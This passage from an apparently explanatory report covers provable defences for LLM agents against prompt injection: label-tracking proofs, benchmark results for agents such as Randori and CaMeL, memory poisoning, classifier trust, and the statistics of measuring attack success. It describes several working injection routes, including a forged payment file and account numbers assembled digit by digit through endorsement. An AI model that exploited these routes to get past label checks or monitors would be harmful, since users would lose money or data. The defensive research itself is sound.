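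- **Skipping never makes a visible outcome less likely.** A hidden computation might loop forever or break a rule, and skipping it avoids both. If it does finish, the labels ensure that it has changed nothing visible. So μ₁ ≤ ω₁ and μ₂ ≤ ω₂.
- **Skipping gives the same result for both versions of the data.** The two versions differ only in hidden data, which the skipping run does not use. So ω₁ = ω₂.
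- **The skipping probabilities add up to at most 1.**

Together these give μ₁ ≤ ω₁ = ω₂ ≥ μ₂, as compatibility requires. In the sign-off example, the skipping run omits the check that depends on the merger, so it gives each sign-off 0.5, which is at least as large as that sign-off's value in either row.

Smith and Alpízar used a similar argument, but they deleted the hidden parts from the program's text before running it. An agent's program is incomplete at that stage because the model writes some of the code during the run. Skipping the hidden parts therefore has to happen as the labels appear, and defining it takes 76 rules.

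The theorem holds for every program in the language and every distribution of model responses, even if an attacker trained the model. It assumes nothing about the parser that turns responses into code. Another theorem covers programs that use endorsement, which weakens the integrity guarantee but cannot cause secret data to leak.

### The model as an oracle

Garby and colleagues wrote both the proofs and the LLMbda interpreter in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A Lean function must always return the same result for the same inputs, so the interpreter cannot just call a model for a random answer. Instead, it takes the model's answers as an extra input, in the form of an oracle.

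The oracle is like a book with an entry for every pair (*i*, *h*), where *i* is the number of the model call and *h* is the conversation so far. At each call, the interpreter looks up the corresponding entry. The call number is necessary because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. When the agent actually runs, the program fills in each entry by sending the conversation to a model over the network. The proofs hold for every possible book, so they don't depend on any facts about the model.

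Garby and colleagues prove that if each entry in the book is drawn independently from the model's distribution *p*(· | *h*), running the interpreter with that book produces each outcome with exactly the probability that the definition uses.

Suppose a program asks the model for two flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, each in its own fork, and returns the number of heads. It reads two entries in the book. The entries are heads then tails with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and tails then heads with the same probability, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.42. It returns 0 with probability 0.49 and 2 with probability 0.09.

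Most agent software has at best a proof about an abstract model of the code. Here the program that calls the language model is the one the theorems describe. Garby and colleagues believe it is the first such program with machine-checked security theorems. Several assumptions remain:

- **Source labels are correct.** If the developer gives incoming email a trusted label, the theorem protects the wrong data.
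- **Every sensitive tool checks labels.** The language tracks labels everywhere, but a payment tool without an assertion would accept an untrusted account number.
- **Each response depends only on the current conversation.** If a model provider carried information over from earlier calls, a secret from a forked conversation could affect a later public answer.
- **The tools are part of the program.** LLMbda represents tools and data sources as functions in its own language, so the theorem does not cover a real bank or mail server.

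For the office assistant, the first two assumptions place the labelling code and the tool library in the TCB, along with the interpreter and Lean.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda called Randori. Like CaMeL, it has a model write a complete program before reading untrusted data. Randori's main novelty is how it retries after a failure. An ordinary retry loop inside LLMbda would spread an untrusted label from a failed attempt to every later attempt.

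Randori therefore lets the model write a program, test it on made-up data with harmless versions of the tools, and revise it after each error. During these tests, payments do nothing and reading a file returns a placeholder. The model then writes a final version, which runs once on the real data, so a failure there cannot influence another attempt. The tests do not reveal label violations, so a program can pass all of them and still stop during the real run.

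The test combined 16 banking user tasks from AgentDojo with 9 attacks and ran each combination three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL with two of the models. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
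| Randori without endorsement | Not run | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | Not run | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | Not run | 37.5% |

Randori always enforces its labels, yet it did about as well as CaMeL run without any policy checks. But the test used only 16 different tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals are roughly ±20 to 25 percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a real difference between the two.

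The large gap between Randori and CaMeL with its checks on also can't be attributed to tracking methods alone, because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, in a less strict form, and lets the planning model endorse particular values. Without endorsement, Randori still completed more tasks than CaMeL, and the looser policies probably explain part of the remaining gap. Garby and colleagues cite another system that became less useful with its policies on. TypeGuard enforces policies similar to CaMeL's through the types of a programming language, and it completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with the policies off and 8 with them on.

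Only 2 of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both used the same task and the same attack. The user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the planning model endorsed the file's contents.

### Why most of the attacks test little

In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or a file that never appears in a sensible program for the user's task. For example, an attacker may want a money transfer when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. A program that the model wrote before reading the attacker's text contains no transfer, so the attack fails even without label checks.

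Only the other 47 combinations test enforcement. They account for 423 of Randori's 1,296 runs, including both successful attacks. Even if one model had a perfect score on all 47, its true resistance rate could be as low as 92.4%.

The benchmark's full set of attacks is a weak test of CaMeL's policy checks, because almost all the attacks failed even without them. Without the checks, only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished and had a security result ended in a successful attack. Every attack in the completed runs failed when the checks were on. The checks can therefore have prevented at most a small share of the attacks, although they blocked many legitimate tasks.

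Two of CaMeL's five failures were in the supposedly easy group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and had a branch for every available tool. The attacker could not add code to this program, but the program acted as an interpreter for whatever the file contained. Writing the plan in advance offers little protection if the plan lets untrusted data choose among all the tools.

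### PerMIT and agent memory

Memory that persists between sessions gives an attacker more time. He can email a false account number today, and the assistant may save the number and use it next month. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system designed to counter this threat and proves two theorems about it, also in Lean.

PerMIT keeps everything from emails, websites and tool results in an untrusted store. The main model cannot read this store and gets only handles, which are names that reveal nothing about the contents. A quarantined model searches the store. Before a value behind a handle can reach a tool or the main model, the system shows the exact value to the user, who accepts or rejects it. A language model can also be the reviewer.

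The first theorem, Action Integrity, applies to single runs. It states that every argument of a sensitive tool call matches, character for character, either something the user typed or a value the user approved for that tool. The proof assumes the user approves only values they intend for that tool.

The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, is a form of noninterference. Take two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices, but with different untrusted content. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the complete records of what the system displayed and what the user decided, and let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the agent's behaviour, including its tool calls and replies. Then

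if *D*₁ = *D*₂, then *B*₁ = *B*₂.

Untrusted content can therefore affect the agent only by changing something in the display record. An investigator can then find where a displayed attack entered, though the attack can still do harm. The theorem doesn't cover timing or runs that stop.

Jiang and colleagues give both runs the same random choices, which makes the model behave like a fixed function and lets them compare the runs step by step. In LLMbda, however, a hidden conversation may need a second model call on one mailbox but not on another. Every later call is then numbered differently and reads a different entry in the book, so two runs with the same book may give different public answers even though no secret has leaked. Comparing distributions avoids this problem. PerMIT also avoids it, by treating the quarantined model as part of the attacker, so that model's calls don't use up any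 of the main model's random choices.

Lean has checked PerMIT's theorems only for a single user, and the proofs for approving a batch of values within a longer run exist only on paper. The checked code is a model of the memory system, and nobody has proved that a deployed version would match it. PerMIT also has a scheme for sharing memories once enough users have approved them. The scheme's bounds on the spread of false entries are also proved only on paper, and they depend on assumed error rates for the reviewers.

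Writing the proof in Lean exposed mistakes in PerMIT's design. In one version, approving a value changed its label in place, and the value kept its number in the store. That number was visible to the main model, and an attacker could influence it by adding other items first. PerMIT now saves each approved value as a new copy with separate numbering.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in an agent's memory for a later session. Against some unprotected agents, 80% of the attacks succeeded. With PerMIT and a reviewer that approved everything, between 0% and 10% succeeded, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when a language model reviewed the requests, but performance on harmless tasks fell somewhat because the reviewers also rejected some legitimate values.

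An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not the other arguments of the call or the reason for making it. Suppose the user approves a payment of $900 to Acme and another of $90 to a second supplier. The assistant could later pay $900 to the second supplier without asking again and without violating Action Integrity, because the user has already approved both that amount and that supplier for the payment tool.

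## Decisions that still depend on the model's judgement

The proofs about labels and spending caps cover rules that ordinary code can check. The office assistant also has to work out what the user wants, choose the steps, and tell an invoice from a complaint. No short piece of code can make these decisions, so a model makes them. Any policy that depends on one of them puts the model back in the trusted computing base.

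A conditional guarantee names the decision it depends on. Let *J* be a judgement such as "this invoice matches an order". With *P*, *u* and *ω* as before, the guarantee has the form:

for every *u*, every *ω* and every other output of the model: if *J* is right each time the program relies on it, then (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ∈ *P*.

The model may get everything else wrong without breaking the policy, so testers know which judgement to examine.

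| Judgement | Guarantee if it is right | What an attacker gains if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's request | The assistant works on the task the user meant | Money or information, if he happens to benefit from the misreading |
| Planning | The steps carry out that task | Possibly a plan that lets his data choose the tools |
| Writing a policy for the task | The monitor allows only what the task needs | Use of every permission the policy grants by mistake |
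| Endorsing data | Each value that becomes trusted is one the user would accept | Control of that value, such as an account number |
| Declassifying data | The released text reveals nothing it should not | Whatever the text contains |
| Classifying content | Harmful text or actions do not get through | A way past the filter |

Costa and colleagues warn that models misread intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. The consequences can resemble those of an attack. An attacker cannot write the user's request and can only exploit an ambiguity already in it. If the user writes "Pay Acme $400" and the supplier list contains both Acme Tools and Acme Travel, the wrong company may get the money.

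Garby and colleagues point out that if a plan in LLMbda contains no endorsement, even a fully compromised model cannot get past the label checks in the tools. The planner is then outside the trusted computing base (TCB) for the rule that no untrusted text may supply an account number. The TCB still includes the planner for the rule that the assistant does what the user asked, because the planner could propose paying a listed supplier that the user never mentioned.

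### Letting a model write the policy

An Android app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions before anyone installs it, and an analyst can read the code to see whether it needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed program and no developer who can choose its permissions in advance, so something has to predict the right permissions from the user's request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The narrowest policy that allows this lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but gives it no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

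The case for letting a model write such policies is that a fixed policy has to allow everything the assistant might ever need. Under its fixed policy, the office assistant may pay any listed supplier up to $10,000 a month. If the user asks it to pay Acme $400, a policy for that task could allow only that payment, so an injected instruction could not send money to anyone else. Few users would write a policy like this themselves, because making the payment themselves would take less time.

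The argument against predicting a policy from the user's request is that requests often leave out information the policy needs. "Sort out the Acme invoice" might or might not authorise a payment. The model could look for clues in the mailbox, but then an attacker's messages could influence the policy. Follow-up requests cause the same difficulty. If the user next asks for a summary of issue 745, the conversation may already contain untrusted text from the issue page. Clearing the conversation before predicting a new policy is secure, but the agent loses the information it had gathered. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, changing the policy safely without clearing the conversation is an open problem. They suggest policy languages precise enough for a program to calculate how each new policy changes the agent's overall permissions.

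Much of the risk disappears if the model can only remove permissions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating-system layer for agents that combines permissions by intersection:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

If a model wrote only the last of these sets, even its worst policy would allow no more than the company's own rules allow, though its mistakes could block legitimate work. For the office assistant, the supplier list and the cap would remain universal guarantees, while the guarantee that this task can pay only Acme would be conditional on the model's policy being right. A model-written policy is worth having on these terms, provided that the model writes it from trusted text alone.

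### Counting the bits in an answer

A wrong judgement usually does less harm if the program accepts only a few possible answers. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that replies to incoming email and uses each email's category as the subject line of the reply. The sending tool accepts only a trusted subject and body. A quarantined model reads the email and picks a category from a fixed list, and the program endorses the result. A malicious email can change which category appears but cannot insert its own text into the subject line.

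A choice among *n* tags passes at most log₂ *n* bits from the attacker to the trusted side. To see why, fix everything he cannot influence, including the user's request, the trusted data and the planner's random draws. If his text can reach the trusted part of the program only through one tag, that part can behave in at most *n* ways. After *k* calls it can behave in at most *n*ᵏ ways, so the total is

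log₂(*n*ᵏ) = *k* · log₂ *n* bits.

With 8 tags, each call passes at most 3 bits. Forty calls pass up to 120 bits, enough to choose among about 1.3 × 10³⁶ possibilities. A ten-digit account number takes 33.2 bits, so 12 calls could carry one.

An attacker's value can gain a trusted label this way only if the program puts the separate answers together, but a planner might write such a program without malicious intent. Suppose the policy forbids endorsing an account number from an email but allows endorsing a single digit. The planner's program could query the quarantined model for the first digit, then the second, and so on. Each answer would be one of ten permitted values, and the assembled number would be labelled trusted even though an attacker chose every digit.

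Repetition therefore needs its own limit. The monitor could keep a running total of endorsed bits, much like the monthly spending cap, and refuse any endorsement that would take the total over the limit. A limit of 12 bits would allow four choices among 8 tags, which is too little information to encode an account number. The total has to persist across retries and new sessions, or a loop outside the monitor could start again from zero. It should also count failures that the program can react to. If the program behaves differently when the model returns none of the 8 tags, each call has nine possible outcomes, and 40 calls can convey up to 126.8 bits.

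A strict overall limit would soon stop an assistant that sorts 40 emails a day. The designer could instead ensure that each tag affects only the reply to the email it labels, so that no later step can combine the tags.

The same arithmetic applies to declassification, where information flows outwards. If the assistant reads secret mail and then sends a stranger one of 8 standard replies, each reply can reveal up to 3 bits. Eighteen replies are enough to reveal a 16-digit card number.

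Counting bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, not how bad they are. Forty emails tagged into the wrong folders are a nuisance. The answer to "Did the user order these goods?" is a single bit, but a wrong "yes" could send $900 to a dishonest supplier. Eleven such errors would cost $9,900, nearly the whole monthly cap.

The designer has to check the worst action that each possible answer from the model can cause. If the policy permits all of these actions, it holds whichever answer the model gives, and that judgement is outside the trusted computing base (TCB). Otherwise, the guarantee depends on the model, even if the answer is a single bit.

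### Endorsement in LLMbda

LLMbda has an explicit construct for relabelling, called endorse, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. The construct takes a target label and a value, and returns the same value with a new label. Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. Writing *pc* for the program-counter label, the rule is:

new label = *pc* ⊔ (integrity of the target, confidentiality of the value).

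If a program endorses a secret password with a trusted, public label as the target, the password becomes trusted but stays secret. If the program endorses a value inside a branch that depends on untrusted data, the value stays untrusted because the program-counter label is untrusted there. So an attacker gains nothing by getting a model to write "endorse" in code built from the attacker's email, as long as the email keeps its untrusted label.

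Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot weaken confidentiality, a property they call insulated noninterference. They consider an observer who may see data of any integrity and is restricted only by confidentiality labels. LLMbda's usual noninterference theorem still holds for this observer, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. A mistaken endorsement could make the assistant pay a stranger, but it could not let that stranger read the manager's budget. As before, a secret may affect whether the program finishes.

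The theorem holds for any division of labels into two independent parts. Swapping the two parts would give a declassification construct that cannot weaken integrity. But if the designer puts the whole label in the part that endorse may change, endorse can remove any restriction and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The basic language lets a careless planner endorse everything it reads, so Garby and colleagues describe two restricted versions. The small-domain version endorses only values from a fixed list. It endorses a copy of the untrusted value, compares the copy with the list, and returns the copy if it matches. Otherwise it returns the original value, still untrusted. Checking the original before endorsing it would fail because the check would depend on untrusted data, which would make the program-counter label untrusted and the endorsement useless. Garby and colleagues leave a formal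 proof of the log₂ *n* bound for this construction to future work.

The other version, robust endorsement, prevents chains of endorsements. Suppose a program endorses text from an email and later runs code built from that text. The code runs as trusted, so any endorsements inside it take effect. Robust endorsement marks each value it relabels and stops the run if the program tries to endorse a marked value again. The parser must also reject generated code that contains the unrestricted construct.

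### The two successful attacks on Randori

When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement from the Randori agent, its completion rate on the banking tasks fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. Three of the 16 tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which the labels block without endorsement. Two of those three are difficult for Randori even with endorsement, so they contribute less to the difference. The size of the loss is uncertain with so few tasks, but some loss is unavoidable because a payment tool that accepts only trusted recipients cannot pay an account named in an untrusted file.

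Endorsement also made both successful attacks possible. In both, the attacker had put a payment request in the file that the user told the agent to follow. The overall success rate was 0.15%, but this attack succeeded in two of three runs with GPT-5.2 and in none of the six runs with the other models.

Without endorsement, the labels block this attack because the payment tool's label check refuses an untrusted recipient whichever model proposes the payment. The experiment doesn't show this directly, since the runs without endorsement used only the two models that had resisted the attack anyway.

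Neither restricted form of endorsement would have solved the problem. The small-domain version would block both the legitimate and the fraudulent payment, because an account number does not come from a short fixed list. Robust endorsement would allow both, because Randori's plans endorse each value once and directly. Garby and colleagues conclude that the authority for these endorsements comes from the user, who delegated the decision to the file by asking the agent to follow it.

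The system can also ask the user about the actual contents, as Prudentia does. The model decides when to request an endorsement, but only the user can give it, so a badly chosen request wastes the user's time without relabelling anything. This puts the user's judgement in the TCB, and someone who glances at a forged payment request may well accept it. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether it is right to reveal private information depends heavily on the situation, and they think the user should approve each disclosure separately.

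### Whether this is a limit of all provenance-based defences

Garby and colleagues argue that the document-directed payment shows a general limit of information-flow defences. To refuse only the fraudulent request, the agent would have to recognise its wording as suspicious, something labels cannot do. In support, they cite four systems that ran into similar cases on AgentDojo: Randori, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, which uses Scala's type system to control what agents' code can do.

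This evidence is weaker than it first appears because it combines two different problems. Randori and CaMeL both failed the payment case, which is outside CaMeL's stated threat model. The other case, which affected CaMeL, TACIT and FIDES, results from how the benchmark is scored. Its text matching can count an attack as successful when an agent quotes a hotel review word for word. All four systems also used the same benchmark, so their shared failures partly reflect its choice of tasks.

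A better argument doesn't rely on counting systems. If the honest file *f* and the forged file *f*′ have the same label, a rule that uses only labels must treat them alike. If it allows the payment requested in *f*, it also allows the payment requested in *f*′, however well the agent tracks labels internally.

The argument depends on the two files having the same label. If the company recorded who last changed each file, the forgery would have a different label from the accountant's original, and a rule could accept only the original. A digital signature from the supplier would serve the same purpose. These measures fail if the attacker takes over the accountant's account or the supplier is dishonest, because the fraudulent request then has a genuine origin.

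A system can also add checks that use neither labels nor a model. For example, the office assistant's supplier list would block a payment to a stranger's account, whatever the file said. Provenance alone cannot separate honest from dishonest instructions with the same origin, but a system that uses provenance can still limit the effects of the dishonest ones. The remaining danger for the office assistant is a false request to pay a supplier already on the list.

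### Classifiers in AgentKernel's trusted base

Another way to deal with that danger is to have a model judge the content. AgentKernel uses language models as judges in two places, although its design treats the agent and its language model as untrusted. A "semantic firewall" checks whether incoming content is an attempt to manipulate the agent. When fixed rules cannot settle whether to allow an action, a "validator" judges whether the action fits the user's goal.

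Zou and colleagues include no language model in their main list of trusted parts. The list consists of a registry of agent identities, the kernel, its three connections to the agent, the operating system's enforcement hooks and the cryptography. In discussing limitations, however, they acknowledge that both classifiers are also inside the trusted computing base, because the classifiers decide what content reaches the agent and which actions go ahead.

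Before a tool runs, AgentKernel lists the files and network addresses it may use, and the operating system enforces that list on the tool and every process it starts. The list can include only what both the agent's signed credentials and the tool's declared permissions allow. If the implementation matches the design, no classifier mistake can give the tool access beyond that limit. But the claim that no malicious instruction reaches the agent depends on the firewall, and the claim that difficult actions serve the user's goal depends on the validator.

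AgentKernel relies on the model to judge which passages in a conversation support each memory. Suppose a conversation contains a trusted public preference of the user's, a trusted secret email and an untrusted public web page. Joining all the labels would make every memory from that conversation both untrusted and secret, so AgentKernel joins only the labels of the supporting passages. If the model identifies those passages correctly, each memory's label is at least as restrictive as its sources require. But an attacker could write text that is hard to tell apart from the user's words, and a false account number might then be stored with a trusted label.

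Zou and colleagues accept this risk to keep the memory usable, and rely on the limits on tools as a second safeguard. FIDES labels data cautiously, which avoids the need for such judgement but blocks more legitimate work.

Zou and colleagues also ask whether better fixed rules could make the validator unnecessary. The design still includes both classifiers, and nobody has yet established how well they resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

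## Measuring how often a trusted model fails

When a policy depends on a model's judgement, testers can estimate how often that judgement is wrong, but they can't prove that it is right. Suppose the office assistant uses a model to decide whether each invoice matches an order. The company tests the model on 200 fraudulent invoices, and the model approves two. The observed failure rate is 1%, but a different 200 invoices might have given 0.5% or 2%, so the company also needs a range around that estimate.

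### The binomial model and two intervals

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on a randomly drawn test. If *n* tests are independent and *p* is the same for each, the number of failures *K* follows the binomial model:

Pr[*K* = *k*] = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* tests fail. A 95% confidence interval is a range that a tester calculates from the results, using a method that captures the true *p* in about 95% of such experiments.

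The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from the binomial formula. Its lower limit is the *p* at which *k* or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the *p* at which *k* or fewer would. The method captures the true *p* at least 95% of the time, and often more, which makes its intervals a little wide.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, approximates the binomial distribution by a bell curve. It contains every *p* for which

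|*k*/*n* − *p*| ≤ *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*. Writing *f* for the observed rate *k*/*n*, the two limits are

[*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a model fails two of 200 tests, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 0.1% to 3.6%, and the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%. The true failure rate could easily be three times the observed 1%.

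Many textbooks give a simpler formula, *f* ± *z* · √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), which is useless for a model that passes every test. The interval then has zero width, as if the failure rate were known exactly. For this reason, Garby and colleagues used the Wilson interval for their Randori agent.

### What a clean run of tests shows

If the model passes all *n* tests, only the upper limit matters, and the tester can put the whole 5% on that side. The limit is the *p* at which a clean run would have a probability of 5%:

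(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the company could say with 95% confidence that the model approves at most 0.3% of fraudulent invoices like those it tested.

Establishing a limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes about 3 million tests without a failure. At one test a minute, that takes nearly six years. If one test fails, the same limit requires about 4.7 million tests in total.

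Repeating the same tests is easier, but it helps much less. In the banking test of Randori, Garby and colleagues ran each of the 47 combinations that tested enforcement three times per model, so a perfect score would be 141 out of 141. If those were 141 independent tests, the lower limit of the Wilson interval for resistance would be 97.3%. Garby and colleagues instead count 47 tests, which gives a lower limit of 47/(47 + *z*²), or 92.4%.

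To see why, let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the attack in combination *i* succeeds. With *n* combinations and *r* runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*nr*).

Running each combination more times shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on how much the combinations differ, and it shrinks only when the tester adds new ones. Suppose 7.6% of all such combinations defeat the model every time and the others never do. The probability that a sample of 47 contains none of the bad ones is 0.924⁴⁷, or about 2.4%, however many times the tester runs each one.

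Even 92.4% is probably too high. The 47 combinations share 16 tasks and 9 attacks, so they are not fully independent, and they are not a random sample of the attacks that a bank's customers will face.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft control engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They wanted software that would fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

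Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and taking a vote. If the programs fail independently, each needs only moderate reliability, which testers can measure. But the argument then depends mostly on that independence, and testers can't confirm it because the programs would fail together too rarely to measure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and there is no other strong evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half.

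The same calculation works for separate tests. Suppose every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely beforehand. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is almost exactly one half, and the chance that the next 9,000 will be is about one in ten. An engineer with better evidence, such as a proof about part of the design, can start from a more favourable assumption, but the extra confidence comes from that evidence.

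Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. The main obstacle to making three million model calls is the cost, but it is much harder to get three million different, realistic fraudulent invoices with known correct answers. If the company has another model write the invoices, the test measures the failure rate only on invoices like the ones that model writes.

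### Why the interval covers only inputs like those tested

The *p* in the binomial model belongs to a model together with a distribution of inputs. Let *D* be the distribution that the tests came from and *D*′ the one the assistant meets in use. If no input is more than *c* times as likely under *D*′ as under *D*, then

*p*(*D*′) ≤ *c* · *p*(*D*),

because each input on which the model fails contributes at most *c* times as much to the average as before. For example, if a new line of business makes some kinds of invoice three times as common and none more common than that, a limit of 0.3% becomes a limit of 0.9%.

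An attacker can make *c* very large. If he sends a text that had one chance in a billion of appearing in the tests, *c* is a billion and the limit is too loose to be useful. If the text could not have appeared at all, no value of *c* is large enough. Larger samples don't help, because they make the estimate of *p*(*D*) more precise but don't bring *D*′ closer to *D*.

Adding a tool changes what the model reads, so old results may not apply then either, even if the model stays the same.

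### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate was near zero. The designers had usually tested them with a fixed collection of old attacks, or with automatic methods that ignored how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and spent far more effort searching for ones that worked. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

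The earlier figures may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about attackers who know the defence and can respond to it. Security engineers normally assume that attackers know the design, and a company can't keep a widely sold product's behaviour secret for long.

The 90% figures have limits too. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, so they didn't restrict computing power or estimate what a typical criminal would spend. They also tested different defences on different tasks, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. Some later systems did better, including the injection-resistant agents that Help Net Security described in 2026.

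An attack that works 90% of the time proves that the model fails at least that often on some input. If a skilled team searches for a month and finds nothing, that proves much less, as Anderson remarked of hired attackers in 1972. It still shows that the team could not find such an input in a month, which is useful to know when the likely attacker has less skill or time.

### Success rates by number of attempts

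Because attackers can try again, some developers now report how often attacks succeed as the number of attempts grows. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates its results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports several of its figures. Schneier on Security gives results on the Gray Swan test for two newer models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
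|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% across 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The best model from another developer in the Gray Swan comparison was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The two tests in the table are different, so the drop from 78.6% to 2.0% does not measure progress between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. The first three rows show that the same model never failed in one environment and usually failed in another, which a single failure rate would hide.

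The figure for one attempt applies to an email that reaches the assistant by chance, while a persistent attacker can expect the higher figure. Neither figure covers an attacker who makes more attempts than the testers did. A reader also needs to know what the percentage counts. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser environments and reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded. That share was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks.

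A 1.4% success rate over 3,000 attacks is 42 successes. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in each environment, there were 30 environments. The 42 successes could all have come from one weak environment, or every environment could have failed at least once. An attacker with 100 attempts would get into about 3% of environments in the first case and all of them in the second. Reporting the share of environments breached within a given number of attempts distinguishes these cases.

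According to The Decoder, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. The clean-run formula gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate in similar scenarios with equally capable attackers.

### Extrapolating to failures that testers have not seen

Several methods estimate failure rates well below what the number of tests would normally allow us to measure. They all use an assumption in place of the missing observations.

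A company can test its model where failures seem most likely. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 announces new bank details, and the company expects its model to fail only on these. If the model passes 3,000 tests on such invoices, its failure rate on them is at most 0.1%, so they contribute at most one failure per million invoices overall. This takes 3,000 tests instead of 3 million, but the result holds only if the model never fails on the other 99.9% of invoices, which these tests don't cover.

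Importance sampling is the general form of this idea. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *Q* that favours inputs likely to cause failures, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). The estimate is right on average as long as *Q* can produce every input on which the model can fail. If *Q* leaves out a whole kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the data.

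In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared importance sampling on small language models with a method that extrapolates from numbers inside the model. Both did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The tests used input distributions with a precise mathematical description. A company's incoming mail has no such description, so the weights *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) would be estimates.

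*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, extrapolates from small tests to large-scale use. Each query has some probability of making the model produce a particular bad output. If that output is one exact string of tokens, a tester can calculate the probability by multiplying the token probabilities, so even a one-in-a-billion chance can be measured without waiting for the output to occur. Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this pattern to forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

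As a simplified example, suppose the model's highest probability of failing on any one email is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 emails, 10⁻⁷ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. If the pattern continues, a company that processes 10 million emails should expect at least one on which the model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

The forecast assumes that the emails the model receives in deployment come from the same distribution as the test emails, and that the pattern continues beyond the data. The first assumption may be reasonable for accidental failures in ordinary mail. It fails for an attacker who searches for the worst email, because he can send it deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur by chance among 10 million others.

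### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used system whose security depends on a model's judgement, and its developer has published error rates for it. In the older manual mode, the coding agent asks its user before it runs commands or changes files. Auto mode gives most of this work to a classifier, which is a second language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the program handles each action:

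- Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check.
- Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review them later in the project's version history.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

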